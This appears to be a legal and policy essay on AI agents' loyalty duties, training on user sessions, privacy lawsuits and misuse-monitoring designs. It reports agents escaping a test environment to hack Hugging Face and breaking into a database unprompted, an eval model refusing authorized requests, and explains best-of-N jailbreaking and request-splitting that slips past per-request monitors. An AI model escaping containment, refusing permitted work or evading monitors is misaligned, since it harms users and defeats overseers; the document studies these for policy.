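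A narrow exception for safety monitoring therefore needn't be disloyal, provided the developer discloses it in advance, examines no more than it needs to and makes no commercial use of what it finds. If the developer also trained its commercial models on flagged sessions, it would benefit from flagging more of them, and would then have a conflict of interest as well as a conflict of duty. Richards and Hartzog suggest that an independent board could approve practices that the law otherwise presumes disloyal. A developer could submit its monitoring rules to such a board, so that users at least wouldn't have to judge the rules themselves.

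OpenAI's current policies on monitoring and disclosure are broader than the exception for lawyers, which depends on serious harm. They allow OpenAI to disclose a user's data over a breach of its terms, such as sharing a password with a family member.

### Senator Warner's bill

Senator Mark Warner's office published a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on June 29, 2026. Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21 and announced it that day as part of a larger package on AI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that the bill was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee.

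The bill is partly about competition. It would let people use an agent of their choice on any online platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, to do what they could do there themselves. In return, the company offering the agent would have to register with the FTC, and the agent would have to meet duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality.

Under the June draft, an agent may collect, use or share a user's data only as "reasonably necessary" to provide the service she has delegated. It may not use, share or keep the data for advertising, behavioral profiling, sale or any other secondary commercial purpose. She can't waive these duties by contract or any form of consent. The draft is stricter than the Stanford brief, since a developer apparently couldn't train its general models on the user's bills even if she wanted it to.

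The June draft has no explicit exception for misuse detection either, and the user's consent wouldn't help here too. A developer would still have some good arguments that the draft permits it. Platforms may block an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud, so a provider that never looked for fraud might soon be unable to offer its service. Also, the ban on secondary uses covers commercial purposes, which arguably don't include catching criminals. But these arguments are weaker for monitoring unrelated to the platform, such as looking for attempts to design a weapon. Congress could settle the matter with a sentence or two.

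Oddly, the draft places the duties on the "custodial user agent", which it defines as software. It forbids conduct that benefits this agent at the user's expense, but any referral fees would go to the company that provides the software. That company must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and it is responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations. A court might well read the ban to cover the company's own gains, but under this wording a company could still argue that one disloyal recommendation wasn't its fault. Genasci Smith and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the duty directly on developers and deployers.

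The draft would probably cover our user's session, because the agent reads her Gmail. It would apparently not cover a coding agent that works only on files on someone's laptop, so it would have done little about the Grok Build uploads. Its definition of a provider also includes a person who runs an agent for herself, so a hobbyist might have to register with the FTC before her own agent could use the new access to platforms. Khan and Pozen's allies could object to that requirement, but opening platforms to rival agents addresses their concern about market power more directly than a duty of loyalty does.

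Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that private lawsuits wouldn't be enough to enforce such a duty, since victims wouldn't notice most breaches and each victim would lose only a little. The draft would have the FTC enforce the duty, with each affected user counted as a separate violation when fines are set. Fines could become very large, but the FTC would still have to discover the breach.

When Warner introduced the bill, he cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into part of the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident is a good argument for keeping records of what agents do, but a weaker one for loyalty to users, because OpenAI was testing the agents and they weren't working for a customer.

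### Testing an agent for loyalty

Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals*, which Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative commissioned, tries to measure loyalty without waiting for Congress. It starts with a contract that spells out the agent's duties and a file listing what the user has authorized, such as spending limits and approved sellers. The agent then goes through 47 scenarios, 40 for consumers and seven for businesses. Seven automated checks test for specific behavior, such as whether a seller's payment influenced a decision. A language model then judges whether the agent's response as a whole was loyal.

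In April 2026, Greenwood ran the test on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, after instructing it to act as a fiduciary. The judge passed 33 of its 40 consumer responses (82.5%) and all seven business responses. In all 47 scenarios, the model also passed the check for letting the user confirm a transaction.

It also passed every applicable check for conflicts of interest, but only three scenarios tested for one. An agent that gave in to a seller's payment half the time would still pass all three in one run out of eight. The result is therefore weak evidence that the agent resists kickbacks, the part of loyalty that worries critics most.

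In one failure that Greenwood describes, the model was too cautious and sometimes refused requests that the user had authorized, saying it might lack permission. This would annoy a user but would hardly be a betrayal. Greenwood also lists several limits: nobody has measured how much the judge's verdicts vary between runs, the model was a stand-in for a real product, and the scenarios were handpicked.

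These results look quite different from those of Wu and others, whose models promoted sponsors. In Greenwood's test, the model had a contract requiring loyalty, while some of Wu's models had instructions to sell. The tests differ in other ways, but they suggest that an agent's loyalty depends heavily on instructions that its developer or deployer writes and the user never sees, so a good score under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

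The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* page describes plans for a neutral service that would rate agents on their performance and loyalty. The lab is working on this with Consumer Reports, which tests products for the public. Greenwood notes that Consumer Reports, in its own user agreement, denies having any fiduciary relationship with its users.

Such ratings could help people choose an agent, but they would reveal little about what happens to the data. Greenwood's test scores the agent's choices. The sample contract limits data use and forbids unauthorized training, but a high score doesn't show that a company has obeyed those clauses. Grok Build could have earned a perfect score despite its uploads.

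The records in Warner's bill have a similar limit. Our user could ask for a list of the agent's actions and learn that it had opened forty emails to compare three health plans, but the list wouldn't show whether OpenAI later used those emails to train a model or sell an ad.

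## Commercial use of agent data and the lawsuits over it

Companies disclose much of their commercial use of agent data in their terms. They train models on consumers' sessions and pay people to read some of those sessions. OpenAI also uses them to choose ads. In 2026 users sued several developers, claiming that they had not consented to such uses or that a company had collected or shared data it had promised not to. No court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of these suits.

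### Training on consumers' sessions

Whether a company trains on a session depends largely on the account type. The table draws on OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, and Google's and GitHub's terms.

| Product and date of terms | Training on consumer sessions | How long the company keeps them | Business plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex (late 2026) | On by default for Free, Plus and Pro; users can opt out | Chats stay until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days, whichever setting she chose | No training by default |
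| Claude, including Claude Code (August 2026) | If the user allows it | Five years if she allows training; 30 days for coding sessions if she doesn't | Separate terms; the consumer training setting doesn't apply |
| Gemini (2026) | While "Keep activity" is on | 72 hours with "Keep activity" off, longer with it on | Some account types are exempt in Gemini CLI |
| GitHub Copilot (from April 24, 2026) | On by default for Free, Pro and Pro+; users can opt out | GitHub's announcement gives no period | Business and Enterprise are excluded |

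OpenAI and GitHub can evidently run an agent for a business without training on the business's sessions. So training isn't necessary for the service, in the narrow sense that the French regulator applied to Windows. Consumers who don't want their sessions used for training have to find the setting that turns it off.

The switch also has gaps. Suppose our user has opted out, and clicks thumbs-down because the agent missed her February surgery. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may then train on the entire conversation. The ChatGPT switch doesn't affect Codex's separate setting for training on the wider coding environment. If she deletes a chat, OpenAI may keep copies it has already de-identified and separated from her account, possibly including copies made for training.

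Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* describes the company's 2025 change to its training policy as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, calls it a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are fair, because existing users had to choose by October 8, 2025, but the pop-up that asked them had the training switch already on. A preset switch would probably fail the FTC's consent test.

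Coding agents gave people even less control. In January 2026, *The Coding Agent Data Deal* reported finding no way for a consumer to delete an individual coding session from Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google's servers. Someone who had accidentally exposed a medical record could only turn training off and wait for the retention period to end, or close the account.

### GitHub's new default

GitHub had told users of every Copilot plan that it wouldn't train on their data, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026). It announced a change on March 25, 2026, in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), and since April 24 it has trained on individual users' sessions unless they opt out. People who had already opted out of letting GitHub use this data for product improvement didn't have to do so again. Students and teachers with free Pro accounts are also exempt,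 according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*.

The data covers most of what a coding agent handles. GitHub lists prompts, the suggestions people accept or edit, nearby code, file names, repository structure and how people navigate the repository. GitHub may share this data with Microsoft, its parent company, but not with outside model providers.

GitHub promises not to train on private repositories "at rest". It says the wording is deliberate, because Copilot processes private code when someone uses Copilot, and GitHub can train on that code. This exception matters more for an agent than for a tool that completes one line at a time, because an agent asked to fix a bug may open half the project, and the exception covers everything it opens.

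A month before it started collecting data, GitHub published what it would collect, which was much better notice than xAI gave. It still treated users who did not object as having agreed.

### Project Lily

Training can involve people reading the sessions. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media on September 14, 2026, reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation. The contractors rated and criticized the replies so that OpenAI could improve them. Internal documents leaked to 404 Media showed contractors training ChatGPT to be less eager to flatter and agree, and to stop describing itself as if it were human.

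The contractors didn't see usernames, but *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they could see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. The summary sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for before and where they might live. A contractor reviewing our user's question about her medical bills might also see that she takes insulin and worries about money.

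Before contractors see conversations, OpenAI runs them through a model called Privacy Filter, which is supposed to remove personal information. The company acknowledges that the model misses uncommon identifiers and can remove too little when it has limited context. It also told 404 Media that sensitive details could get through. Even a filter that caught every name could leave enough detail to identify someone. Anyone who knew the family might easily recognize a woman who had surgery in February while her brother was waiting for a biopsy.

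Opting out of training should keep a conversation away from reviewers who work on improving the model. But OpenAI also lets staff and contractors read content to investigate abuse, handle legal matters and provide support. It says it logs all access and limits it to people who need it. On the same help page, it asks users not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used", even though it also invites them to connect their mailboxes.

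When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats, the company didn't answer. It pointed to a help page only after the article was published. Someone who works with the prompts told 404 Media that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analyzing their conversations. That is one person's opinion, but users do seem to regard their chats as private. When Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Even so, nearly half had discussed health topics in them.

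Within days of the report, two users filed a proposed class action. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Human review itself is hardly in dispute, but it is less clear whether a help page was enough to tell people about it. In the GM case, the FTC required a separate and prominent notice, a standard that would favor the users.

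In Europe, a company that removes names from people's data may still have to tell them who will receive it. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that this duty applies when an organization collects the data, even if the recipient can't identify anyone. So OpenAI couldn't defend a lack of notice by arguing that its contractors didn't know whose chats they were reading. It could still argue that its privacy policy gave sufficient notice by mentioning service providers.

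Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use human reviewers. Anthropic confirmed that people review chats from users who allow training, after it removes account identifiers. Google includes a line in Gemini telling users that people review some saved chats, a simple solution that OpenAI could copy.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads appear below answers on the Free and Go plans. The system chooses them partly from the current conversation. If personalization is on, it can also use past chats, memories and how the user responded to earlier ads. If personalization is off, it can still use the current conversation. Users on the Free plan can avoid ads by accepting fewer messages and losing some tools, such as image generation.

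OpenAI gives advertisers total views and clicks, but not users' chats. It can still learn more about its users through ads, because its privacy policy allows it to receive purchase records from advertisers to measure whether an ad worked.

Our user has a Plus subscription, so she sees no ads. If she used the Free plan, she still shouldn't see an insurer's ad under her comparison, because OpenAI doesn't place ads near conversations about personal health. But the system would have to recognize that the conversation is about health, and it might mistake a question about deductibles for one about personal finance. The rule also covers only where an ad appears, not whether a chat about her surgery could influence an ad beside a later chat about holidays.

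OpenAI says ads run on separate systems from the chat model and don't influence its answers. If so, it has avoided the most obvious conflict of loyalty. Outsiders could test this claim fairly well by asking the same questions from accounts with and without ads. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of ads, which removes the problem as long as the company keeps that promise.

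### The claim that ChatGPT's site passed queries to Meta and Google

A different suit concerns tracking code on ChatGPT's website. The plaintiff, Saje Lim, alleges that code from Meta and Google passed on her queries about her health, diet and a business project, along with identifying information. ClawBeat's *Humans Are Reading Your ChatGPT Chats, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) summarizes this suit under a headline about human reviewers, but it is unrelated to Project Lily.

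A similar complaint against Perplexity explains how this could work. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026) reports that a user filed it on March 31. According to PPC Land, the complaint describes the Meta Pixel, a script that website owners add to their pages to send Meta information about what visitors do there. If a visitor is logged in to Facebook in the same browser, a cookie called c_user links the activity to their profile. Another cookie, called fr, can track people who have no Facebook account.

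Companies commonly use such scripts to measure their own advertising. Finding one on a page doesn't prove that it sends the text of a query, since the page's owner can configure it in different ways. Recording the website's network traffic could show whether the script sent that text on a given day. Neither complaint would prove that material an agent reads in someone's mailbox was sent the same way.

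In papers filed in August in a San Diego federal court, probably in the Lim case, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had consented by accepting terms stating that information about her use, "including their prompts, may be disclosed to third parties" (quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026).

This defense has some weaknesses. "Third parties" could mean the company that hosts OpenAI's servers or Meta, and few readers would treat these as equivalent. OpenAI also tells consumers that it does not share their chat content for marketing or advertising, which is hard to defend if Lim is right about the trackers. The date she accepted the terms may matter too, because OpenAI rewrote its language on marketing partners in both April and May 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies.

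Courts don't always accept that a user has seen the terms. In a dispute over automatic renewals, a federal judge found that the notice of terms on Grok's sign-up page was not reasonably conspicuous and refused to send the case to arbitration. That ruling doesn't bind the judge in OpenAI's case, and OpenAI's sign-up page may be clearer.

### The Comet suit

On November 27, 2026, two Californians, Sean Libiran and Megan Martin, sued Perplexity over its AI browser, Comet. They allege that Comet kept sending Perplexity the address of every page they visited after they had turned off access to their browsing history (Bot Mutiny, *Class Action Says Perplexity's Comet Browser Sent Page URLs*, 2026).

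Comet automatically installs several browser extensions. According to the complaint, one of them monitors the active tab and passes each new address to a second, which sends it to a Perplexity server that suggests prompts. The message includes the full address, with any search terms in it, and identifiers for the device and the visitor. The plaintiffs say this happens on every page until the user starts a conversation with the assistant in that tab.

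The apparent purpose was to prepare suggestions such as "Summarize this article" for a side panel. The plaintiffs reply that Comet didn't need the addresses while the panel was closed and couldn't show any suggestions. Comet could presumably wait until someone opened the panel, which would delay the suggestions slightly.

The setting was on by default. Faisal (2026) reports in *Perplexity Sued Over Comet Browser 'Sending Browsing History' After Users Opted Out* that it was labeled "Comet Assistant" and described as letting Comet "access your browser history, navigate the web, and interact with sites". Perplexity might argue that the switch controls what the assistant may do, not what the browser sends. Google made a similar argument about its activity switch, and a jury rejected it. Perplexity would also have to explain why the text below the switch promised that "Comet sends data to Perplexity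 only when necessary to complete your request". The plaintiffs say they never opened the assistant, so there was no request to complete.

Libiran says he used Comet for online banking and to read about symptoms and medications. Martin says she researched child custody and the child welfare system. Page addresses alone could reveal a lot about either of them.

These are only allegations, though a capture of Comet's network traffic could easily test them. The complaint includes no independent test results and doesn't identify the versions of Comet it describes. Perplexity had not publicly responded by November 29.

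### How a privacy complaint becomes a wiretap claim

The Lim and Comet suits both rely on wiretap laws that legislators first wrote for telephones, partly because the California Invasion of Privacy Act allows damages of $5,000 per violation. The law also lets plaintiffs sue without showing that a company sold their data or raised their insurance premiums. The claim has several steps, and an AI company can contest each one.

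The plaintiff first has to show an interception, which under the federal Wiretap Act means using a device to acquire the contents of a communication. Contents are what someone communicates, not facts such as when they communicated it. The federal appeals court that covers California has held that a basic web address doesn't count as contents, but has suggested that an address containing search terms might. This probably explains why the Comet complaint stresses that Perplexity received the "full-string" address.

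The interception also has to happen while the communication is in transit. An agent that opens last month's bills in Gmail is reading stored messages, so our user would have a weak wiretap claim over them, even if her session revealed far more than a list of web addresses.

The defendant must also be an outsider to the conversation. A party to a conversation can't wiretap it, and when our user types a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI is the other party. Plaintiffs can get around this in two ways. Lim alleges that OpenAI helped Meta and Google listen to its conversation with her. Libiran and Martin allege that Perplexity listened to their communications with other websites. In 2020 the same appeals court refused to treat Facebook as a party to people's visits to other websites, even though code on those pages sent it copies of their requests. That ruling should help the Comet plaintiffs.

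Federal law generally requires consent from only one party, so OpenAI's own agreement to the trackers might defeat Lim's federal claim, unless the purpose of the interception was to commit a separate crime or tort. California requires consent from every party, which could protect people who never chose to use an agent, such as our user's brother.

*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes *Chamberlain v. Granola*, a suit against the maker of a meeting assistant that transcribes what it hears through a customer's computer, without appearing in the meeting. The complaint alleges that on some plans Granola uses anonymized meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out. The suit concerns the other people in the meeting, who can't opt out and may not know that the assistant is there.

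California courts disagree about whether a company that provides technology to one party in a conversation is eavesdropping on the other. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman says she phoned a Chipotle restaurant and reached SoundHound's voice agent, which took her name and card number. If SoundHound was simply Chipotle's tool, like an answering machine, it was not eavesdropping. A federal court applied this reasoning in *Graham v. Noom* (2021) to a company that recorded visits to a website for the site's owner.

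Other judges look at what the company could do with the data. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), a federal judge held that a provider able to use the communications for its own purposes is a third party, whether or not it does so. Another judge applied this "capability" test in *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a case about Google's AI software for customer service calls. The judge let the claim proceed because Google could plausibly use the calls to improve its models.

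Under this test, a company's training policy can make it liable. Thompson quotes SoundHound's privacy policy, which states that the company uses conversations to improve its services, as evidence that SoundHound was an outsider. Unfortunately, this may encourage companies to disclose less about training. A better response would be to give up the ability to train on the calls, by contract and by technical means. *Ambriz* leaves some doubt about whether a contract alone would be enough.

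Recent rulings have favored both plaintiffs and defendants. In August 2025, a jury found Meta liable under California's law for collecting health information from users of Flo, a period-tracking app. Two months later, in *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center*, a federal judge rejected a claim over Meta's tracking code on a clinic's website because Meta hadn't read the data while it was in transit. He called the law's language "a total mess" and urged legislators to fix it.

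For AI assistants, the clearest recent ruling is in *Thele v. Google*. The plaintiffs alleged that Google turned on Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default, which let the model analyze private messages. In July 2026 a federal court dismissed their complaint for lack of standing, because they hadn't shown a concrete injury. Bleicher and Landis report that the plaintiffs hadn't identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed. The plaintiffs also couldn't seek an injunction, since they could turn the features off themselves. They have since amended the complaint.

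The Comet complaint avoids both problems. It describes the pages that Libiran and Martin visited and alleges that turning the feature off made no difference. Thompson instead sued in state court, where standing rules can be looser. *Thele* doesn't decide whether an assistant may lawfully read people's mail by default, but it shows how hard it is to sue over that without knowing what the assistant read, and usually only the developer has those records.

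### Whether training on real sessions makes agents better and safer

The strongest defense of commercial use is that made-up training tasks can't cover everything real users do. They may never include a scanned bill with the total cut off, or a user who forgets to mention her surgery. If an agent learns from a correction in one person's session, it can give other users better answers.

Over the past year, GitHub trained its models on sessions from Microsoft employees, and it reports that programmers then accepted more of the models' suggestions in several programming languages. It gives no figures, and people sometimes accept bad code, so the improvement is hard to judge. The experiment offers some support for training on real sessions, but not necessarily for collecting them from anyone who overlooks the opt-out setting, since Microsoft could ask its employees to take part.

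A developer could ask for volunteers or pay them. It would get fewer sessions, and the volunteers might not be typical users. But GitHub already does without sessions from its business customers, who presumably write some of the most useful code. Filters also can't protect everything. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* points out that training can teach a model how a person solves problems and makes decisions, which no one can redact like a Social Security number.

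The safety argument is stronger in some ways. OpenAI says that user data improves its models' safety as well as their abilities, and Project Lily gives a believable example. Several lawsuits allege that a sycophantic ChatGPT model contributed to suicides. Reviewers who teach its successors to flatter people less may prevent serious harm, and they probably need to read real conversations to notice the problem.

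But a less sycophantic ChatGPT is also a better product. The conversation, the contractor's rating and the resulting model are the same whether OpenAI calls the work safety or product improvement. A rule allowing training "for safety" would permit nearly all of Project Lily, and an auditor probably could not separate the two purposes afterwards.

OpenAI's Daybreak program, which gives approved users access for more sensitive cybersecurity work, raises the same difficulty. During Daybreak sessions on a personal account, OpenAI may use the content to improve its models even if the user has turned training off. OpenAI says this helps it strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. Sessions with skilled security researchers would be very useful for that, but also for making a model better at cybersecurity, and OpenAI can sell such a model.

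Anthropic's exception is narrower. When its systems flag a consumer's conversation for safety review, Anthropic may use that conversation to improve its detection of policy violations, including by training models for its Safeguards team, even if the consumer has refused ordinary training. A classifier that scores conversations for signs of misuse can be separate from the model customers pay for, so Anthropic could keep flagged sessions out of the commercial model and have records to prove it. OpenAI can't make that separation when it is making ChatGPT itself safer.

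## What safety monitoring needs to see and who holds the data

A developer that keeps safety data out of its commercial models still has to decide how much of that data to collect. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about this in public. In June, Anthropic told business customers with zero data retention that it would keep their sessions for 30 days to look for misuse if they used its most capable models. In August, OpenAI announced a way to look for the same kinds of misuse without letting its staff read the sessions. By November Anthropic was offering something similar, but neither company extended these protections to consumers.

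### Attacks that look harmless one request at a time

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes attempted misuse ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. The company monitors for people developing offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone is using a customer's stolen credentials. It also monitors for harmful actions that no user intended, such as an agent breaking into a database on its own initiative.

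Both companies screen each request as it arrives, even for customers with zero data retention. This can catch someone who asks outright for help with an attack, but it works less well when the attacker splits the work across requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Network administrators ask questions like these in their work. It is a little more suspicious when one person asks both, but that person could still be an administrator.

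Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as another example. An attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get through. If a model's safeguards stop 99% of these attempts and each attempt is independent, the attacker has a 95% chance of at least one success after 300 tries (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A system that remembered the earlier tries could have blocked the account long before then, instead of treating each new try like the first.

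Real attacks can be more elaborate. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organizations, described in Anthropic's September threat intelligence report. An AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Monitoring therefore requires some record of past activity, but it is less clear that it requires the full text. A developer could keep only its classifiers' verdicts, as Anthropic already does for API customers with zero data retention. That might be enough to catch best-of-N jailbreaking, which should leave a long run of suspicious scores. It would probably miss Houze's attacker, whose two questions might both score near zero. The developer could instead store a short description of each session, but it would have to guess which details would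 matter later. This is a good reason to keep the text for a while, although it doesn't settle who should keep it.

### Ten million sessions and a hundred cases of misuse

Serious misuse is rare, so most alarms from even a very accurate classifier will be false. Suppose a developer handles 10 million sessions a day, 100 of which involve serious misuse, and its classifier catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent sessions. These invented numbers give the following results.

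| | Serious misuse | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 | about 10,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,905 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,095 flagged sessions are misuse, or 0.94%. If people checked every flag, they would read about 106 sessions to find each case of misuse. At five minutes per session, reviewing a day's flags would take 841 hours, a full day's work for about 105 people. Over a year, they would read about 3.65 million sessions in which nobody did anything seriously wrong.

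If these errors were random, someone who used the agent once a day would have a 31% chance of at least one false flag in a year. In practice, the errors would fall mostly on people whose honest work resembles misuse, such as security researchers and toxicologists, and some of them would be flagged repeatedly. The user comparing health plans could be flagged too. Her agent has collected medical details about her and her brother while working out what insurers would pay, and a classifier might mistake that for insurance fraud. A reviewer would then read her bills and the email about her brother's biopsy.

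Catching all of the misuse would barely change these figures, since it would add only five true alarms. The false alarm rate matters far more. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could raise only 95 false alarms a day, or one in about 105,000 innocent sessions.

The result also depends on how common the misuse is. If 10,000 of the day's sessions involved fraud, nearly half of the same classifier's flags would be correct. Flags for ordinary fraud could be fairly reliable, while nearly all flags for something as rare as an attempt to build a biological weapon would be wrong. The rare case may still justify the monitoring, because one successful attempt could kill many people.

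A developer can add a second automated check so that people read fewer sessions. Suppose this check clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real cases. About 100 false alarms and 86 real cases would remain, so nearly half the flags would be correct, but another nine or ten real cases would be missed. This estimate assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first, whereas two models reading the same text will probably make some of the same ones.

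More context would help the second check. A nurse's question about lethal doses looks less alarming alongside a month of questions about drug charts and shift schedules. OpenAI argues that context from several interactions helps separate legitimate activity from misuse. Keeping earlier sessions could therefore spare some people from human review, but software would have to examine much more of what everyone does.

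### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic designated Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as its first "covered models". Both use the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic's *Covered Models* stated at the time that the company would keep these models' prompts and outputs for at least 30 days on every platform that offered them, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic has since added four newer versions to the list, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

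The rule affected organizations with zero data retention, which had to allow retention wherever they wanted to use a covered model. They could do this in one workspace and leave zero data retention on in the others, or keep using older models. Nothing changed for consumers or for businesses on Anthropic's standard terms, because Anthropic already kept their sessions.

By default, no Anthropic staff can read the retained conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers can look at one, and only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it. The system logs each access, and reviewers can't suppress or change the log. Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. For customers who use Claude through Amazon or Google, the retained data stays with that cloud provider.

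These are fairly strong limits on individual employees. A reviewer couldn't read a bank's sessions and then hide it. They constrain Anthropic itself less, since the company approves the reviewers and could change the process. Eligible organizations can add their own encryption keys and get logs of who accessed their data, which gives them some ability to check on the company.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would bring "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)" but called retention essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that companies did find it difficult to use the models with sensitive information.

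Many of their objections had more to do with their own obligations than with distrust of Anthropic. A bank that lets a new vendor store its data may have to notify all its customers and update its contracts. Some companies must follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, drug safety reports or information that could move a share price. If an Anthropic reviewer opened such a file to rule out misuse, the customer might be in breach of those rules, even if Anthropic had chosen the reviewer carefully.

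### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on August 19. An API customer with zero data retention stores its prompts and responses on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions there for patterns of misuse. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity.

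OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against an account, but its staff can't see the content, even after a flag. A customer that thinks the alert is wrong can check its own records and send OpenAI supporting evidence. The exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material still applies.

OpenAI also described a version in which it stores the content on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. In either version, the customer's keys prevent OpenAI's employees from reading the sessions, but the monitoring software can still read them, which it has to do to judge them.

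OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September. By late November, its documentation for API customers listed the customer-controlled version and two less generous ones. With advance written notice, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer. Under Private Retention, it then keeps that customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and people can review it only if the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and have people read it if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

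OpenAI's promise of zero data retention for its best models therefore has an exception, which is similar to Anthropic's rule. The main difference is that OpenAI would apply it to selected customers, while Anthropic applied it to everyone who used a covered model. Selecting customers spares most innocent ones, but OpenAI has to suspect a customer and warn them before it can collect the evidence.

OpenAI's `/v1/agents` service isn't eligible for zero data retention, with or without Private Safety Processing, or for either fallback arrangement. It keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and other stored data until the customer deletes it. A business that knows this can still build its own agent on an eligible OpenAI service.

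### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a security group for large financial institutions helped define who would hold the data and the keys, and when, if ever, a person could look at the data.

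Under this design, the customer keeps its sessions in its own cloud account. Automated systems analyze a rolling window of them and send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Storing the data themselves, managing the encryption keys and having fully automated review are separate options for customers, so a company that wants all three has to turn on each one. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

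The public beta opened in November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. According to Pogorelec, each flag produces a "Safety Case" that the customer can load into its usual security software and that contains no prompts or responses. On Amazon Bedrock, and where Google manages the deployment, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and all the data stays in its environment. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the conversations.

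"Zero data retention" is a slightly odd name for this because, as The Stack points out, customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. A law firm that used to keep no record of its sessions now has to create and protect one.

Willing's headline about Anthropic dropping its requirement is also too strong, because the 30-day rule remains the default for covered models, according to the November version of Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications until they move to the new system, and some companies that build products on Claude can extend this to their business customers. Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, and applying for the new safeguards doesn't guarantee access, according to the application form in Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*.

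### The three designs compared

| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | With Anthropic or the customer's cloud provider | On infrastructure the customer controls, or encrypted on OpenAI's | In the customer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer, if it chooses that option |
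| What signal leaves | Approved reviewers can open the flagged content itself | OpenAI gets the alert's category and severity; the customer gets the full alert | The customer gets a Safety Case without prompts or responses |
| Who reviews alerts | A small group that Anthropic approves | The customer | The customer, if it chooses fully automated review by Anthropic |
| What an investigation can reopen | Sessions from the past 30 days, and flagged ones for longer | Whatever the customer still has and agrees to share | Sessions in the customer's storage, which Anthropic's staff can't read |
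| Who misses out | Organizations that can't accept retention, which must use older models | Consumers, ineligible businesses and users of `/v1/agents` | Consumers, businesses that Anthropic hasn't approved and, for now, Microsoft Foundry customers |

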